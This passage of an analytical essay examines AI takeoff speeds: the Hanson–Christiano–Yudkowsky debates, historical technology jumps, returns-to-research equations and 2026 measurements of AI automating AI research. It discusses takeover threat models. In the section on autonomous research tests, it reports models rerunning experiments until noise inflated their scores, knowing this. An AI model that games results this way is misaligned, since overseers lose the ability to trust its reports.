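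The point about feedback is right, and it applies to Bostrom's ratio as well as to Yudkowsky's recursion. A fast-growing system does not give its owner a growing lead if rivals have similar systems. But Hanson's picture of modules has held up poorly, because a single training procedure has turned out to improve many of a language model's abilities at once.

Hanson allowed one exception, brain emulation, which he had conceded in 2011 could bring a sudden gain. Any technology that is nearly worthless until it is nearly finished could do the same, and Christiano centred the argument on this possibility.

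### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano published "Takeoff Speeds" in February 2018. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor as the main defender of gradual change, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

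Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast by recent standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while the world economy has recently taken nearly two decades to double. If successive doublings took sixteen, eight, four, two and one years, output would grow eightfold in the last seven years, and Christiano would call this slow. He argued that a slow takeoff even means faster progress, because weaker AI would already have transformed the world by the time superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so AI's large effects might still come later than in a fast takeoff.

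Christiano's definition covers total output, whoever owns it, so the speed of takeoff and the concentration of ownership can vary separately. Suppose thousands of firms own a new machine economy that doubles every month, while the old economy grows by 3% a year. When the new economy makes up 0.03% of output, few people may notice it. A year later it is larger than the rest of the economy, and world output has more than doubled without first completing a four-year doubling. Christiano would have to call that takeoff fast, even though no single project has come to dominate. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* draws a similar contrast between Christiano's continuous acceleration and a switch to a new growth mode.

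| | Many parties share the growth | One project takes most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year doubling comes first | Christiano's main expectation | A leader pulls away after years of visible change |
| No four-year doubling first | Hanson's new growth mode, if the change were abrupt | Yudkowsky's foom |

Christiano's main argument was that a somewhat worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. He therefore expected somebody to build the worse version first, and expected it to change the world before the more powerful one arrived. He thought most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

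Humans and chimpanzees look like another exception, and Christiano considered them the best argument on the other side. He answered that chimpanzees had never been selected for skill at science or engineering, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful and so should find general abilities earlier and in weaker forms. Yudkowsky replied that humans had not been selected for skill at physics either, yet a fairly small genetic change had produced a mind that could learn it. He concluded that some designs must gain a great many abilities at once. He was right that such designs exist, but this does not show that engineers who test and sell each model along the way would reach one without warning.

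Christiano agreed with Hanson about the importance of small improvements, widespread investment and economic measurement. Like Yudkowsky, he expected AI to eventually speed up its own development and believed that powerful AI might not do what people want. This last point separates him from Hanson, who expected property and law to protect people as long as machines developed together. Christiano thought a slow takeoff would change the conditions under which people had to make AI safe. He once remarked that an early general AI would almost certainly give its owner a decisive advantage if it were introduced into the world of 2018. He did not expect anyone to gain such an advantage, because by the time that AI was built, the rest of the world would have AI nearly as good. This makes it less likely that one group of people could use AI to take over, but it does not by itself make the AI trustworthy.

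### How often does technology jump?

Hanson and Christiano both relied on the historical claim that large advances usually arrive in small pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson described the question as how "lumpy" progress is. He cited evidence that academic progress is not lumpy in any field, judging by how often researchers cite each paper. Citations are an indirect measure, though, since they do not show how much a machine improved.

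AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked at performance directly. The researchers collected suggestions of sudden advances, chose measures for which they could find historical data, and extended each earlier trend to see how many years ahead of it a new record was. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, a new value of 800 would represent a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called jumps of ten years or more substantial and those of a hundred or more large. They called a jump robust if it also clearly broke with a well-established trend. Under AI Impacts' (2019) rules, a century's worth of progress that only made up for a century of stagnation did not count.

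| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Robust jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the ten events behind the robust large jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles and a superconductor that works at unusually high temperatures. On average, robust large jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in a trend.

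Some of these jumps came from gradual improvement that passed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one first flew the whole way. It was about four times as fast as the best liner. The jump would have surprised anyone who followed only crossing times, though people who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted it. AI could cause a similar surprise if its abilities improved steadily but were of little use in research until it could do the last few steps without people.

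Jumps also tended to mark the start of faster growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, people who have just seen a jump should expect further rapid progress.

The researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on the base rate for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. The size of a jump also depends on which curve one extends. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend in warship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Only two of the trends the researchers studied, chess ratings and image recognition,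 concerned AI, and neither jumped by ten years. The image-recognition record covered only a few years of competition, and chess is a single task.

Jumps were also much more common in product features, such as ship size, than in other measures. The sixteen product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. This gives Christiano some support, since people usually care more about overall performance than about one feature. The *Great Eastern* was enormous but lost money for years. The first transatlantic cable took sixteen hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month. Among the ten events, only nuclear weapons gave their owner anything close to a decisive strategic advantage, and they came from a government project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The study therefore gives good reason to expect occasional surprises, but it contains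 no example of a small project that outgrew the world.

### The 2021 dialogues

Yudkowsky answered "Takeoff Speeds" line by line on 14 September 2021, and he and Christiano then argued in an online chat. Yudkowsky rejected world output as a measure of AI's power. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but regulators took far longer to allow its sale. He thought smarter AIs would face the same delays until they were smart enough to get around governments.

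If Yudkowsky is right, the economy can look normal while AI gets dangerously close to a takeover, and a four-year doubling of economic output would be a poor warning sign. But his view was also hard to test, because its most distinctive predictions concerned the last moments before a disaster, and nobody would be left afterward to settle a bet. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit when events surprised other people, and told him he had to state his own expectations in advance.

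They disagreed most about whether a slightly worse AI would have a slightly smaller effect. Yudkowsky said that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and attracted a tenth as many transactions. He also repeated his comparison with a nuclear reactor, saying there is a "very huge gap" between a multiplication factor k of 0.999 and one of 1.001. The gap becomes huge only after many rounds. After a hundred rounds, 100 neutrons would become about 90 in the first case and 111 in the second. As in 2008, the comparison does not establish how long a round of AI improvement would take.

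Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. He guessed that AI's impact would then take about a year to double, and that later doublings might take six months, then three. If the halving continued, an infinite number of doublings would fit into two years. His gradual takeoff therefore ends in much the same explosion as Yudkowsky's, but the buildup is longer and more visible.

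Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about investment. Christiano thought surprises like AlphaGo happened when a large laboratory entered a field that small teams had neglected. He thought this was very unlikely with an AI worth trillions of dollars, because many companies would already be spending heavily on every promising approach. Yudkowsky replied that this assumed a world without secrets, in which everyone knew the right approach. In the real world, he argued, people had spent huge sums on transport and weapons while the Wright brothers and the builders of the first reactor worked apart from those efforts.

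So far, as Christiano expected, several companies have competed to train similar language models on enormous budgets. But competition and heavy investment have not prevented a large and lasting lead in one part of the industry. Christiano predicted that the chip designer Nvidia would be unable to keep selling its processors at about ten times what they cost to make, and that it would lose ground to other companies involved in AI. Instead, Nvidia became one of the biggest winners of the AI boom.

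### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one prediction they could check within a few years. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an AI built before the contest an 8% chance of winning gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

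Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that in July 2025 Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42. It worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, but experts had to translate the problems for them and the computation took two to three days. OpenAI's system also scored 35, and Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. Christiano accepted that the prediction had come true.

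Both men had thought it unlikely that an AI would win gold, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the same reader would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit.

Christiano had also said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would raise both less if the AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems. Since both systems failed on the sixth problem, the smaller increase seems appropriate.

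The medal probably provides less than one bit of evidence about takeoff. Christiano had pointed out in advance that there was almost no trend to extend, and that automated theorem proving had received little investment from companies and had little economic value. His view of gradual progress applied mainly to crowded and profitable fields, so the contest hardly tested it. The forecasts also took little thought. Before the result, Christiano recalled in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had at first thought 2025 was completely out of reach. He had raised his estimate within a week just by looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He added that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the subject on which they disagreed most.

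The systems' scores also depended on the choice of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. With a slightly different set, the same systems might have earned a silver medal or a perfect score.

A gold medal also does not distinguish well between a fast takeoff and rapid progress that many companies share. Two companies announced the same score within days of each other, after solving the same problems. This is only one contest, but the tie is more relevant than the medal to Hanson's original question of whether a single project would leave the others behind.

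## What do models and measurements say about AI doing AI research?

An AI's medal in mathematics is only indirect evidence of whether AI can improve AI. In 2008 Yudkowsky had no measurements of that feedback, and Hanson told him to consult growth economics. Researchers have since added AI to an equation economists use to explain how research produces ideas. They have also begun to measure how much AI research AI already does, and whether this has sped up progress.

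### An equation for the loop

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain why growth in rich countries had not sped up, even though they had employed more and more researchers for decades. He argued that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, estimated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

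To apply the equation to AI, let A be software efficiency, which is how much a system can do with a given amount of computation. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

(dA/dt)/A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

where c is a constant and the left-hand side is the growth rate of A. The exponent λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52% faster, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress half as fast once the software is four times as efficient.

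The returns exponent r is λ/β. If research effort keeps doubling at a steady rate, efficiency eventually doubles r times for every doubling of effort. So as long as people do the research, efficiency growth depends on how fast the research workforce grows, for any value of r.

This changes if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run, so R rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table compares two values of λ when β is 0.5.

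| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Researchers needed to keep up the pace after a fourfold gain | 3.2 times as many | 7.2 times as many |
| AI researchers the hardware can then run | 4 times as many | 4 times as many |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.11 times |
| Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

Progress accelerates if λ is 0.6, because the software supplies more new researchers than the harder ideas require, but at 0.35 it supplies too few. Shulman's 2008 equation for brain emulations was the special case in which λ is 1.

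The last row shows that an explosion can be gradual. In the λ = 0.6 column, efficiency in theory becomes infinite after about fifteen years, but the first thousandfold gain takes half that time. An r slightly above 1 therefore does not produce the takeoff of days or weeks that Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky. Such a takeoff would require a very short first doubling or a λ much larger than β.

The equation can also be used to define Yudkowsky's multiplication factor k. Suppose one doubling of software efficiency adds s doublings to the total research effort. In the long run, that extra effort supports r × s further doublings of efficiency, so k is r × s. When people do nearly all the research, s is close to 0 and k is small, even if r is large. When AI does everything on fixed hardware, s is 1 and k equals r. If k is below 1, progress continues because the researchers keep working, but it doesn't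 sustain its own acceleration. A reactor's chain reaction, by contrast, dies out when k is below 1.

### How much computing power do ideas need?

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents methods for estimating r from past research. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in computer vision had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, and preliminary work suggested a somewhat higher figure for language models. If AI could simply replace those researchers, 1.4 would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

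But the researchers also had more computing power every year, and they used it to test their ideas. A simple way to allow for this is to write research effort as a Cobb–Douglas function, R = C^a·L^(1−a), where C is computing power for experiments, L is labour, and a is the weight on computing power. If C is fixed and AI supplies L, only the labour part of research effort grows with A, so the feedback's effective exponent is r × (1 − a).

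The choice of *a* matters a great deal. Suppose effective research labour has been growing 1.6-fold a year and computing power for experiments fourfold, both rough guesses that forecasters have used. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, while other forecasters have assumed about threefold. The table gives the effective exponent for each rate.

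| Weight on computing power (a) | Efficiency improves sixfold a year | Efficiency improves threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.81 | 2.34 |
| 0.4 | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.34 |

The same history can therefore support an explosion or rule one out. The exponent falls below 1 when computing power gets slightly less than half the weight at the sixfold rate, or just under a third at the threefold rate. Ho and colleagues' estimate is good evidence that software has improved very quickly, but it cannot separate the contribution of people's ideas from that of larger experiments.

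*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes this objection to the higher estimates of r. A summary posted beneath it gives growth rates of 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software, based on one laboratory. Dividing software growth by labour growth alone gives about 1.3. Giving computing power a weight of two-thirds reduces the effective exponent to about 0.3. The article proposes experiments that could narrow the range, such as randomly assigning research teams different computing budgets and measuring how much each discovers.

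Even the Cobb–Douglas function may overestimate how much AI would speed up research, because it allows ever more labour to make up for a shortage of computing power. If every promising idea needs a large training run, a million AI researchers with hardware for a thousand runs can test only a thousand ideas at a time. Research effort then stops rising, and with β at 0.5 each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. However, more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and better researchers waste fewer experiments. How much this helps depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in a large model. The Transformer's advantage over older networks was much smaller at small scale, which suggests that researchers could easily miss some important ideas in small experiments.

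Companies can also add hardware. If the number of AI researchers grows with both hardware and software efficiency, progress is still fast when r is below 1. With r at 0.7 and hardware growing fourfold a year, software efficiency would eventually improve about 25-fold a year. This growth could transform the world in a few years, but it would slow if a company could no longer buy more chips.

### Models of a whole takeoff

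Tom Davidson built the first detailed model of this kind at Open Philanthropy in 2023. His compute-centric framework assumes that AI's abilities rise steadily with the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. As AI becomes able to do more jobs, it speeds up research on software and chips and adds to the output that pays for both. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports his prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

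In Davidson's model, takeoff is fast but has no sudden jump, partly because he assumed that small increases in training produce small increases in ability. If Yudkowsky was right about thresholds in intelligence, the model would not capture them. The model also describes AI progress as a whole, so its three-year takeoff is a forecast for the world and not for a single company.

Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, and studied a narrower case in which software improves without additional hardware. In a 2025 paper, he and Daniel Eth argued that fully automating AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden then used Jones's equation to simulate one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their main uncertainties were the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the value of r, the diminishing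 returns to parallel labour, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They drew r from a range of about 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

They estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. This partly supports Yudkowsky, since a software loop might well produce years of extra progress without new chips. But even ten years' progress in one year is far slower than the foom that Hanson thought he was arguing against. The result also depends on the initial speed-up, because a tenfold jump in speed compresses ten years into one by itself, as long as ideas don't get much harder to find.

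In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, combined forecasts of dates and takeoff speed in its *AI Futures Model*. The model covers the path from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually every mental task. An important intermediate step is automating research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. The model's forecast for fully automated coding was three to five years later than that of the group's earlier model, in large part because the group assumed that partly automated research would speed up progress less.

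Some economists and forecasters think all these models focus on the wrong effect. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy. Research needs experiments, equipment and data as well as thought, so automating only the thinking would leave it short of the other inputs. AI that could do a wide range of jobs would produce more of all of them. Their position is close to Hanson's, and if they are right, a company would need inputs from a large part of the economy to keep using its AI to build better AI. But research labour is a tiny part of the world's labour, so AI could automate it long before automating most jobs. Even if automating research contributed only modestly to the economy, it could still have a large effect on AI itself.

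### Who does the work now?

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on its use of AI to build AI. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs this information while the world considers slowing frontier AI down. It used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (work without AI) to 5 (AI working entirely by itself). Epoch AI has used the same range for a list of more than sixty research tasks.

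According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of the measured work completely by itself.

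This is a remarkable change in six months, but the 26% doesn't measure k or the speed of research. By Amdahl's law, if Claude's 26% of the work took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The gain is probably larger because AI also helps with much of the rest. It could be smaller if Claude leads the easy tasks and people still wait for experiments. Claude's ratings of its own contribution may also be too high.

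The amount of code that companies produce is even harder to interpret. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems' abilities, examined what it would mean if Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code as before. AI may have made coding at least 23 times as fast, but extra code soon loses its value, so researchers spend the saved time on other things. Or coding may have sped up much less, and extra code is very useful. The eightfold increase fits both explanations, so it is little evidence of how much more research the company gets done, which is what s depends on.

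The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the new bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. Claude speeds up much more of the work than Engelbart's tools did, but people still limit how far the self-improvement loop can run as long as they have to check the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the company's agent use, code, experiments and researchers' time, and describes its coding agents' performance as uneven.

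### Can AI do research by itself?

For s to reach 1, AI would have to choose the ideas as well as carry them out. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether two models could do this by rediscovering a recent training method they had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

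OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous assessment that ignored how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better, and both understood that this would inflate their scores. A person would therefore have had to check everything they reported.

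Newer models knew the human method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored best by partly rebuilding it, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. None fully matched the original result. This suggests the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. In Yudkowsky's terms, a research loop of only these models would have had a k well below 1 on this task. But the test used one invention, and companies do not ask AI to work alone. An agent that runs a researcher's experiments can speed up progress even if it never has a good idea.

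Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most earlier tests gave too favourable a picture because they used narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the graders may have preferred their own approaches.

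Agents also did poorly on a narrow task that people had already worked hard on. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) estimated that a further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. After more than $10,000 of spending on agents, it estimated that they could match people only on budgets of $0 to $3,000. β describes how the cost of a 1% gain rises. Methods like this could eventually provide much better estimates of r, because they record what each improvement cost and who made it.

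All three tests use models from the summer and autumn of 2026. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those from a year earlier. The results do not show how long the weakness will last.

### Has progress sped up?

AI progress began to accelerate before AI did much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. Three of its four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the cause was the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. People developed that method, so faster progress alone does not show that AI is improving itself.

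In late 2026 METR tried to separate the two causes at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal test scores, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the difference. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

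This is the best direct evidence so far of the feedback Yudkowsky described, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind its conclusions, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests. It is only 1.4 times if the trend includes other companies' models. The tests also favour tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

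Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the pace of progress has doubled, AI must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. First, capability depends on training computation as well as algorithms. If both had contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Second, better algorithms need both labour and computing power for experiments. If a is 0.5, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so Cotra's range of two to three times for algorithms means four to nine times for labour. Third, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

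Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because they would get in each other's way. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction between faster researchers and more researchers when he argued against Hanson in 2008.

Other estimates of the labour speed-up needed to double progress differ widely. Redwood Research guesses five times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and reports that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. Anthropic had earlier said that doubling progress would take about ten times the gain it was then observing, which would mean a fortyfold speed-up if that gain were fourfold. The main disagreement is about how much computing power limits research, so uncertainty about a makes productivity surveys hard to interpret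 and r hard to estimate.

Cotra's first step also depends on how much AI progress comes from algorithms. If most of it does, algorithmic progress must speed up by closer to two times than three to double the overall pace, which requires a smaller gain in labour. A software loop could also affect more of the progress than if capability came mainly from larger training runs. But even a large share for algorithms would not show that r is above 1 on fixed hardware, because researchers may need more and more computing power to find the next improvement.

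METR's result does not show this either. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive and then stops improving at research. Progress would jump even if k were never above 1, then slowly return to its old pace as ideas got harder to find. If k is above 1, the pace should keep rising without faster growth in hardware or staff. One doubling could occur in either case. Several more years of similar measurements might distinguish the two, particularly if they included a period in which a company's computing power stayed level.

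The speed-up surprised some of the people who study it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Mowshowitz puts the measured pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and he and Cotra both calculate that a naive extrapolation leads to self-sustaining improvement or superintelligence within about a year. That extrapolation assumes each gain in capability will keep producing a similar gain in research speed. The tests of independent research give some reason to doubt this, because current models are bad at choosing ideas and judging results, which are part of the work still left to humans.

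### Would the gains stay with one project?

Even if r is above 1, it is above 1 for everyone with similar technology. Most estimates of r also come from whole fields, in which researchers read one another's papers and use one another's code. A company that wants to outgrow the world has to keep its discoveries secret and may lose access to other people's.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and five companies with equal hardware and AI researchers share everything they find. One of them then withdraws to work alone. With a fifth of the research effort, it progresses at 38% of the old pace. The other four still share and progress at 88%, more than twice as fast as the company that left. If r is above 1, their advantage grows, because recursion favours whoever starts with the larger pool. This is a version of Hanson's 2014 question about how a small project could improve software faster than everyone else together.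 If none of the five shares anything, they all slow to 38% and none gets ahead.

A company could still win by automating its research first. Its advantage would depend on the initial speed-up and on how long rivals take to follow. With a three-month head start, the company would gain three extra months of progress if automation doubled its pace, or 27 if automation made it ten times as fast, before counting any further acceleration. AI companies' recent leads have been only a few months, so the advantage would be modest at METR's estimate of a doubled pace. It could be decisive at ten times the pace, unless AI had also made rivals ten times as fast at copying.
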